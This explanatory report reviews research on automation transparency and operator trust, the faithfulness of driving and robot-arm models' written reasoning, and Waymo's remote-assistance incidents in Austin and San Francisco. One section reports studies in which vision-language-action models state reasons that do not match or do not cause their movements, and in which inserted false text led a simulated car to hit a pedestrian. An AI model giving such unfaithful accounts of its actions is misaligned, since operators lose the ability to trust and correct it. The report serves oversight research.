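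People tend to reject too much good advice from an unreliable system and accept too much bad advice from a reliable one. The more transparent display removed the extra rejections of good advice from the software that was 65 per cent reliable, but did not reduce the extra acceptance of bad advice from the software that was 90 per cent reliable. This is probably because people check a system less when it is usually right, and they can't spot a mistake in an explanation they haven't examined.

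The measure of accepting good advice was also unusually strict, because participants had to choose the recommended vehicle and correctly say whether the software's information was accurate. The improvement may therefore partly reflect a better understanding of the software, not just more willingness to accept its advice. To count as rejecting bad advice, participants only had to choose the other vehicle, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

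Transparency did least to help people catch the rare mistakes of a well-made robot, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

### Experienced pilots check less

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, studied 12 commercial pilots, all but one of whom had more than 10,000 flying hours. The pilots acted as ground operators and had to find diversion airports quickly for six aircraft at a time. Software recommended a runway for each aircraft. In two of the six scenarios, pilots saw only the recommendation. In another two, they also saw the probability of landing at the first attempt, and in the other two, they saw the reasons for that probability as well.

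Trust increased with transparency (p < .05), and checking decreased. Pilots opened the weather reports or approach charts behind a recommendation 62 to 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the recommendation, compared with 28 to 44 per cent when they also saw the probability of landing (p = .015). They checked other airports less often when the software gave a good chance of landing, down from 74 to about 38 per cent of cases, but still checked them about three-quarters of the time when it gave a poor chance.

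The pilots seem to have used the probability sensibly, to decide which aircraft needed more attention. The reasons made little further difference to what they checked. After the experiment, one pilot suggested what he or she thought was a better way for the software to choose airports, but the software already used essentially that method.

According to the abstract, pilots agreed with the software more as transparency increased, but this effect was not statistically significant (p > .10). A more serious limitation is that the software always recommended the runway its algorithm rated best, and the experimenters never made a recommendation wrong on purpose. The study therefore can't show whether pilots had become more efficient or more complacent.

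The difference would matter if the software used bad data. If one recommendation in 20 relied on out-of-date weather data and only a pilot who checked would notice, the fall in checking would raise unnoticed errors from roughly 1.8 to 3.2 in every 100 recommendations.

### Does reading explanations add to the workload?

Wright and colleagues expected transparency to increase decision time and workload because operators would have more information to read. The results mostly contradicted this.

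| Experiment | Decision time with more transparency | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, hazards on current route | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Wright and colleagues, hazards on both routes | No significant difference (10.9 seconds without reasons, 12.5 with) | No significant difference |
| Mercado and colleagues | No increase | No increase |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Shorter | Lower |
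| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Shorter | Lower |

In the last two experiments, the display did some of the participants' work. For example, seeing how the software had adjusted a travel time for a storm saved them from doing the arithmetic. But people also decide faster and feel less burdened when they stop checking, so faster decisions and lower workload are good signs only if operators aren't missing more mistakes.

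A workload questionnaire can also fail to show that an explanation worsens performance on another task. In the second convoy experiment, participants who saw the reasons and the age of the information spotted an average of 40 threats on the camera feeds, compared with 48 for those who saw the reasons alone. The difference was just short of significance (p = .052). A remote operator reading a long message from one vehicle may likewise fail to notice a problem with another.

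Time pressure makes explanations harder to use. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) cites a study of collision warnings in which longer spoken messages cancelled out the benefit of a reliable system. In the paper's own driving simulator study, 30 people used one voice assistant that explained everything at once and another that first said what was happening and gave the reason only if the driver asked. Drivers found the second more natural and thought it responded faster. However, they might have had to take the wheel at any moment, unlike someone monitoring a survey vehicle.

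Letting people choose when to see an explanation might spare them unnecessary reading. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with the vehicle task. Participants chose the more transparent display for 41 per cent of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a wrong decision would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate than when the researchers chose the display for them.

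Operators who have to ask for an explanation may therefore not ask when the stakes are highest. They may also skip the explanation because a case looks easy, which is a particular problem if the robot has overlooked something.

### Overtrust without an explanation

People sometimes rely on faulty machines that give no explanations, as participants did when they followed the evacuation robot during the staged fire alarm. Complacency can therefore arise without explanations, although critics of transparency sometimes treat explanations as its cause.

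The first convoy experiment shows something similar in a calmer setting. People who saw only recommendations accepted more than half of the wrong ones, although they knew the agent was not completely reliable. Of the eight participants who accepted all six wrong detours, six were in this group. The instructions may have contributed. Participants were told that each detour was at least as safe as the original route, which gave those who knew nothing else about the detour some reason to take it.

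Leaving out explanations is therefore not a safe default. To judge an explanation, we need to compare the mistakes people miss with it to those they miss without it.

### How consistent are the results?

In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, when the researchers chose the display, participants decided faster with the more transparent version but not more accurately. When the researchers combined these results with those from their group's earlier experiments, transparency improved accuracy, reduced decision time and workload, and increased trust. The combined results are stronger evidence than any single experiment, but they come from one research group using one kind of task, and many of the participants were students.

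Reviews of other work are also broadly favourable. *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, by Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, reports that a 2024 review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency in safety-critical work improved situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies of experts in nuclear control rooms (Skraaning and Jamieson) and ship navigation (van de Merwe and colleagues) that generally support a performance benefit. These studies matter because their participants knew the work, unlike most of the students.

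The evidence on catching mistakes is less encouraging. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites several vehicle experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the automation, and one in which they rejected bad advice less often and became worse at telling good advice from bad. Taylor and colleagues describe a 1996 target-recognition study in which the same level of transparency produced the best performance when the software was reliable and the worst when it was not. They also cite a later study in which transparency reduced the harm from unreliable software, so it is still unclear how transparency and reliability interact.

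Reviews that focus on trust provide less evidence about this problem. Ranjan and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on explanations in automated vehicles, with a median of 40 participants per driving experiment. Explanations usually increased trust, though not always significantly, and significantly improved understanding wherever researchers tested it. But participants mostly experienced a simulated or filmed journey and then completed a questionnaire. This method can show whether passengers feel more trust, but not whether remote operators would correctly choose which recommendations to reject.

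Other findings suggest that transparency has limits even as a way to raise trust. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that trust did not increase further when an interface also showed uncertainty. That may be appropriate, since learning that a robot is unsure should sometimes lower an operator's trust. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes research on whether people think less of a robot after seeing it make a mistake, even if they can see its reasoning, and the title suggests that they do.

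### When is more transparency worth having?

The case for transparency is strongest when operators reject too much good advice. Gegoff and colleagues found that transparency solved this problem for unreliable software, and the other vehicle experiments mostly suggest the same. These results may justify showing the robot's reasoning if a needless abort has serious consequences and a missed fault has minor ones.

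If the main danger is that the operator will miss a fault, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that a short reason can help when the operator has separate information to check it against and enough time to do so. "Surfacing because position uncertainty has passed 80 metres" is useful to someone who can see how long the vehicle has been without a fix. If the last fix was two minutes ago, the message is a reason to suspect a fault. A detailed account of the vehicle's calculations would be harder to check and might only make its decision look more convincing.

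The experiments may also overstate how vigilant operators would be at work. The software in the vehicle and convoy tasks was wrong between 10 and about 38 per cent of the time, and in at least three of the vehicle experiments, people learned after every mission whether they had been right. A good commercial robot makes far fewer mistakes, and its operator may not hear about them for hours. If people check less as a system becomes more reliable, they would probably check such a robot less than the students checked the software.

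Rare mistakes also make overall accuracy almost useless as a measure. If a robot's advice is wrong 1 per cent of the time, an operator who accepts everything is right 99 per cent of the time. To see how operators handle 50 wrong recommendations, researchers would have to record about 5,000 decisions. They could find out much sooner by planting mistakes in a training simulator, as long as the mistakes were rare enough that operators didn't start looking for them.

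## What happens when the explanation is wrong?

In most of these experiments, the robot's advice was sometimes wrong, but the explanation correctly described the robot's reasoning. The explanation can also be wrong or misleading. An operator might then stop a vehicle that is driving well, or fail to help one that needs it.

| What goes wrong | Driving example | Likely mistake by a remote operator |
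|---|---|---|
| Right action, wrong reason | The car brakes for a pedestrian but reports a cyclist | Doubting a car that is driving well |
| Wrong action, plausible reason | The car stops in the middle of a junction and reports that it is giving way to an ambulance | Leaving it there, in the ambulance's way |
| True but partial reason | The car slows for a speed bump and reports the bump, but not that a camera has failed | Expecting it to carry on normally |
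| Honest report of a mistaken perception | The car stops for a plastic bag and reports an animal in the road | Waiting for the animal to move |

An explanation can be faithful and still be false. The car reported an animal, and it did stop because it detected one, but the detection was wrong. The ambulance may also be the real reason the car stopped, but it doesn't justify stopping in the junction.

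A wrong explanation can come from either of two faults. If the car reports a cyclist instead of a pedestrian, its detection software may have misidentified the pedestrian, or the program that writes the explanations may have chosen the wrong word. A wrong word affects only the explanation, but a car that mistakes pedestrians for cyclists may also misjudge how fast they will move. An operator who reads only the explanation can't tell which fault occurred.

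### How passengers respond to a wrong reason

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States 10- to 30-second videos of a simulated driverless car in situations such as a flat tyre or a pedestrian jumping into the road. Each person saw nine situations three times. The car drove the same way each time, but its explanation was either accurate, wrong about the reason, or wrong about both the action and the reason. For example, as the car braked for a pedestrian, it might say that it was braking for a cyclist, or that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

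| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All the differences between accuracy levels were significant (p < .001). People lost confidence in the driving even though it never changed, which the researchers hadn't expected. Confidence was about 0.45 points lower still when the announced action would have caused a crash.

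Participants had reason to lose some confidence in the driving if the car had mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, but little reason if a separate program had just chosen the wrong word. They had no way of knowing which had happened.

The errors were also unusually easy to notice because participants could see the road and saw all three versions of each situation. An operator with only a map and a line of text might miss the same error and keep trusting the vehicle. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts tended to overlook wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. Operators who do notice a wrong explanation will probably also think less of the vehicle's driving, as the participants did. How often that leads to an unnecessary abort is unknown, since participants only stated a preference and never took control.

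### When a specific explanation exposes a detection error

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, studied explanations that faithfully reported what a car perceived, even when it was mistaken. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three simulated rides of roughly four to six minutes each. On one ride, the car's explanations used vague terms such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any detection errors. On the other two, the explanations were specific. One of 22 contained a detection error on one ride, and 12 of 24 did on the other. The errors included calling a car a van and reporting that a green traffic light was switched off.

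Passengers could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The averages below come from the study's preprint, *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024).

| Average response | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
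| Button presses | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

When half the explanations were wrong, passengers were significantly more anxious than on either of the other rides, and felt less safe than when only one was wrong. Vague explanations had no clear advantage over specific ones with a single error. The preprint's abstract reported that hiding errors made people feel less safe. The published version rightly drops this claim, because the two averages are almost identical.

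The extra anxiety was a drawback if we consider only the ride itself, since all three rides were safe. The researchers made sure that detection errors never affected the driving. But a real car that misidentified half of what it described would probably not stay safe for long, so feeling less safe seems a more accurate judgement of the car than feeling reassured. The experiment can't settle this, because its errors had no consequences and the researchers set no error rate for the vague ride, so they couldn't compare the same faulty car with and without its errors hidden.

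The case for exposing errors is stronger for operators than for passengers, because operators can act on them. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that exposing errors could help operators recognise when to take control and help developers improve the detection software, but they tested only passengers. A passenger who is told about a cyclist can look out of the window and see that the person is on foot, whereas an operator without a camera view could not detect the error from the explanation alone. An operator with a good view of several cars might stop them over harmless errors, such as a van labelled as a car. It would help to mark which errors could affect the driving.

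### Why language models make wrong reasons harder to spot

The chat interface MIRIAM could give only the reasons that an expert had supplied, whereas a language model can write a fluent reason for almost any behaviour, with or without evidence. In some systems, one program drives and a language model describes the drive afterwards from video or logs. Its explanations, like those from the surrogate decision trees, are only guesses at why the driving program acted as it did.

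Many newer vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, write out their reasoning before they act. This looks like a solution, since the reasoning comes first. However, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe such a model in a way that shows the gap:

chance of this text and this action, given the view = chance of the text, given the view × chance of the action, given the text and the view

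The model's action depends on the camera images as well as the text, so during training it can learn to choose movements directly from the images while writing reasons that have no effect on what the robot does. *Faithful* reasoning must both match the movement and influence it, and researchers have tested both.

### Does the stated reason match the movement?

Foutter and colleagues divided a driving model's text into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether these parts agreed with the camera view, with each other and with the planned movement. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, a model trained only to imitate demonstrations passed every check 27.7 per cent of the time. Further training for accurate driving raised this to 43.4 per cent, and training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 61.4 per cent. Some of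 that last gain may reflect a closer match to Gemini's judgements rather than greater consistency, because the reward came from a program trained on those judgements.

The researchers also added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Their model produced an appropriate reason and a matching movement in 7.6 per cent of them, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Both did badly, and the difference, about five scenes against three, is weak evidence that one model is better. In one scene, another tested model produced a reason to slow down for a cyclist, then a plan to speed up.

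Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took scenes in which the model's text said the car would move left or right and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one collection. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, about as often as expected by chance. The test may slightly understate how often Alpamayo-1.5's path matches its text, because a path that moves left around a van and then returns to its lane could end on either side.

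Robot arms show the same kind of mismatch. In an example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the robot's text correctly plans to pick up a tin of soup, but its arm grasps the cream cheese. The paper's method generates several possible movements, simulates the result of each, and has a second model pick the one that best fits the text. This improved performance by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar tasks. If the plan is wrong, though, the method makes the robot follow the wrong plan more reliably.

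### Does changing the reason change the movement?

A robot's stated reason can match its movement without having influenced it. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of several driving models with different information removed. Removing the written reasoning barely affected planning quality, but it fell a lot without the car's speed, recent path and navigation instructions. A version with neither reasoning nor camera images planned at least as well as a full version. The researchers suspect that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the movement. But they compared separately trained models, so the result doesn't show whether any one model uses its own text.

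Manalu and colleagues tested this directly by editing the text of four finished models and measuring how far the planned path moved. Any change of wording can disturb a model, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after a paraphrase

In AutoVLA and another model, ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path by an average of only 3.3 per cent of the shift caused by blanking out the cameras. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it by 15.7 per cent. These models seem to need some text, but its content seems to have little effect on the path. Changing the meaning had more effect on Alpamayo-1.5, moving its path by 14 to 19 per cent on the same measure.

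Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *VLADriveBench* that ORION's stated intentions about speed agreed with its driving 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the situation. An operator comparing the two would have found the text convincing, but its meaning wasn't controlling the car. When the researchers took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout another drive, the planned path shortened by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85.

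Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning. When the researchers inserted a false report of a car on an empty road, the simulated vehicle travelled about 20 metres less in six seconds. When they inserted text stating that the road was clear while a pedestrian stood near the kerb, the vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when using its own text. The same false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the effects are probably exaggerated, because the simulator looks different from the real roads on which the model trained.

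Alpamayo-1.5's text influences its driving but describes the vehicle's direction poorly, while ORION's text describes the vehicle's speed well but doesn't control it. Neither is a satisfactory explanation. Giving the text tighter control of the vehicle would make the text more faithful, but a mistake in the text could then cause a crash.

How much the text influences the robot also depends on what the camera already shows. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm on ten tasks that all began with the same scene, so the arm could identify each task only from the text. Naming the wrong objects in its reasoning cut its success rate from 97.3 to 76.5 per cent. Naming the wrong objects in its instructions cut the rate to 11.5 per cent, but adding the correct reasoning to those instructions raised it to 59.3 per cent. In three other sets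 of tasks, where the goal depended less on language, wrong reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 percentage points. An operator who corrects the robot's text may therefore change its behaviour in some situations but not others.

Training also matters, though the evidence on it is mixed. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), the paper behind this robot arm's software, reports that reasoning learned only by imitation did not protect performance when conditions changed. Performance fell by 32.0 percentage points with the reasoning and 31.6 without it, so the paper recommends also rewarding the model for completing tasks. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that text had three to five times more effect on Alpamayo-1.5 than on an earlier version without reward-based training. But Song and colleagues found that reward-based training did not substantially restore the link between reasoning and driving.

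### Checking the stated reason

The easiest check is to compare the explanation with the vehicle's logs. Software can flag a contradiction if the explanation reports slowing down while the speed rises. For the pedestrian whom the car called a cyclist, the detection log can help locate the mistake. If it lists a pedestrian, the program that wrote the sentence was wrong. If it lists a cyclist, the error came from the detection software, and a simple comparison would pass the explanation as correct. Logs can't expose a reason like ORION's, which matches the behaviour but didn't cause it, and checking each statement won't reveal a failed camera that the explanation never mentioned.

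Engineers can go further by altering the stated cause and running the software again. If the car's explanation for braking is a pedestrian, they can erase the pedestrian from the recorded images and see whether it still brakes. They should also erase something irrelevant, because a model that reacts to any edit could otherwise appear to have given the right reason. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that driving models changed their decisions about equally often whether the hidden object was relevant or not, whereas people changed theirs only when it was relevant.

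This test can also reject a true reason. A car approaching both a pedestrian and a red light might still brake with the pedestrian erased, even though it had responded to both. If the car no longer brakes, the test shows that the pedestrian mattered, but not that the written reasoning did. To test the reasoning, engineers have to edit the text, as Manalu and colleagues did, or cut it short and see how far the action changes, as in *Fast ECoT* (2025). These tests require time and access to the software, so they are suited to use before deployment or when investigating an incident, but not by an operator with a car stopped in a junction.

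An operator can check the explanation against the evidence if the interface shows them side by side. With a cropped camera image next to "animal in the road", the operator would quickly see that the "animal" was a plastic bag. But the image shows what was in front of the car, not why the car stopped. If the software chooses the image, the operator may also not find out about an ambulance behind the car or a failed camera. A slow underwater link may not carry an image at all. People also don't always use the evidence on their screens, as the students in the vehicle-choice experiments showed.

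When the evidence doesn't support any one explanation, the software can report "cause unknown". As an invented example, suppose a program explains 100 unexpected stops and gets 20 wrong. If it instead reports "cause unknown" for 25 of them, including 15 it would have got wrong, five of the remaining 75 explanations are wrong. The error rate drops from 20 to about 7 per cent, but the operator loses ten correct explanations. The operator must also still decide what to do about the 25 unexplained stops, and may need the camera view or a colleague's help. The five remaining errors are harder to deal with because the program didn't flag them as uncertain, and an operator who has seen it report "cause unknown" 25 times may be more inclined to believe the explanations it does give.

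## What have driverless taxis shown about remote help?

When a driverless taxi can't determine what is happening or what to do next, it can send a question to a remote person. That person may misjudge the scene, and the vehicle may act on the wrong answer. Two well-documented cases involve Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. In one, an agent answered a question wrongly, and in the other, the cars sent more questions than the agents could answer.

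### How Waymo's cars ask for help

Waymo's remote agents respond to requests from its cars rather than watching them continuously. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which software assigns to an available agent trained in that kind of question. The agent sees live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. The agent answers the question or suggests a path, and the car decides whether to use the advice.

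Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the company's remote assistance in a February 2026 letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the practice. Some requests only ask an agent to check whether a cabin is clean or occupied, while others ask for a way around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and McNamara says it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. It can also reject a suggestion or delay acting on it. In one example, the car waited to follow an agent's proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

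This arrangement relies on the car to detect that it needs help. Waymo's agents normally wouldn't see a stuck vehicle that hadn't requested help, whereas participants in Bogg and Birrell's monitoring experiment could at least notice one.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but not all the vehicles are on the road at once, so mileage is a better guide to the workload. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of agent time a week, or at most about ten seconds per mile on average. The time spent helping vehicles must be lower, because agents also wait for requests and some of them deal with collisions.

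Waymo's fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles by October 2026, and the company was aiming for about 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to press reports collected in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). There doesn't seem to be a newer public count of agents. At February's ratio of agents to vehicles, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars have been making fewer requests per mile.

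### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining the event. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account:

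1. The bus stopped in the right westbound lane, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.
2. An empty Waymo car heading east stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the left westbound lane, which lay between the bus and the Waymo car.
4. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
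5. Another vehicle passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

There was no crash. The car had stopped correctly and its query was about the right thing, so it would probably have done better without help.

The question showed the agent what the car could not determine, but combined two questions in one. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The wording also left out why the car had stopped, what its sensors had detected, its confidence level, and what it would do after each answer. An agent who knew that "No" would send the car past a bus might have looked again. The NTSB has published only the wording of the question, so the agent's screen may have shown some of this information.

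The public account doesn't establish what the agent saw, either. The three vehicles in the nearer lane could have briefly blocked the camera's view. The agent could have been looking at an old image, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. These are guesses, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't determine the cause.

Waymo says that its cars can reject bad advice. This protects people better against some mistakes than others. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist. In Austin, the agent gave the car wrong information about something it had been unable to determine itself, and checking the road for obstacles wouldn't have revealed the error.

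The car could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that its sensors had put the chance of active signals at 90 per cent, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance of active signals is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8 per cent

If agents are right only 95 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 32 per cent. Both figures are too high when the car could wait briefly instead of passing. A "No" from a second agent would reduce the 8 per cent to about 0.1 per cent if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but they wouldn't be if both agents were looking at the same blocked view. Nobody outside the investigation knows the car's confidence level or how much weight its software gave the answer. Still, calibration clearly matters in both directions here, because a car can also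 rely too much on its remote agent.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, fairly cites the event as a reason to doubt companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had a slow connection. Neither is an obvious explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. A picture delayed by a fraction of a second would still have shown them.

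### The other school bus violations

Remote assistance can't be blamed for every Waymo car that passed a school bus. A month before the Austin event, Waymo had recalled its software because of a different fault, which it described in a report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo's cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After a software change in August 2025, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The recall report doesn't mention remote assistance, and a car wouldn't request help if its software misjudged the situation with high confidence.

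The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the company said the update was complete. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents, so it may find out how many followed a wrong answer from an agent.

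The number of violations is also unclear. Press reports still give 19 for Austin, but that total can't include the January event, because NHTSA had already mentioned the same figure in an email to Waymo on 24 November 2025 (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is encouraging, although a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

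### Too many questions in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

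Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose well above usual and agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

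Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo logged as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, so comparing it with the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate for dark signals. Waymo also points out that experts would have to review each stop to tell whether the car needed the help it received. Researchers face the same difficulty with aborted missions at sea.

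*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and seven incidents blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The agency admits it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but says its staff were too busy to record every incident.

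The backlog doesn't explain every problem. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car at the substation where the power cut began shortly after 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests. The largest number of reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new rides evidently didn't clear the streets quickly.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. But the software and its management are hard to separate here. When its service was much smaller, Waymo chose to have its cars send requests for confirmation, and by its own account it had not yet adapted that practice to the size of its fleet.

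### The cost of asking too often

Each request for help may have been sensible on its own, since a car that is uncertain about a dark junction should usually ask for it when an agent can answer in five seconds. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain at the same time.

In a hypothetical example, 50 agents each take 20 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 150 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, cars hardly have to wait. At 180, only 20 per cent above capacity, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about six minutes to reach an agent.

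Real queues can grow faster than this, because a waiting car may block others, which then also need help. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some stalled taxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order. He suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause worse delays than a shortage of agents alone.

A car should therefore consider the likely wait before it asks. If B is the expected harm that an answer would prevent, c is the cost of each minute spent blocking the road, and t is the wait in minutes, asking is worthwhile only if

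B > c × t

If an answer prevents £2 of expected harm and each minute of blocking traffic costs £1, the car should ask a remote operator when it expects to wait less than two minutes. If it expects to wait six minutes, it should cross the junction cautiously or, if crossing is too dangerous, pull over out of the traffic. The decision to ask should depend on the expected wait, which is longer in a blackout than on a quiet afternoon.

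Many of the questions also concerned the same power cut. Waymo says it can now mark an area as having a power cut, which informs every car there and reduces the number of requests. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. Both changes make sense, although marking an area incorrectly could mislead many cars at once.

Adding agents would help too. At a later city hearing, Waymo's representatives said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. They also said the surge in requests had caused delays on the emergency hotline, as SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports. If so, the cars' requests were delaying people trying to report blocked ambulances.

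### What seven companies disclosed

Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 to ask how their remote assistance worked. His office published its findings in March. All seven refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. The table combines their replies with the delays they reported to his office.

| Company | What the remote person can do | One-way communication delay |
|---|---|---|
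| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve the vehicle's proposal | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 milliseconds from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
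| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Waymo was the only company with agents overseas. About half of its agents were in the Philippines, where they needed a local driving licence but not a US one. Waymo has a tool that lets a US agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February it had been used only in training.

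Markey's office considers the differences in delay a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That is a concern for Tesla, whose operators can steer, but it matters much less when an agent spends several seconds reading a question while the vehicle stands still. The office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. In the San Francisco blackout, the delay that mattered was the wait for an agent, and Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" gives little indication of how long that wait can get in an emergency.

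The companies' case on delay is stronger than their case for keeping figures on remote help secret. McNamara argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of a car's performance, since the car resolves most of them itself. But Waymo could publish the number of requests that its agents answer. It regards these figures as trade secrets, as do several other companies. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent, but this change in the mix doesn't show how often its vehicles need help.

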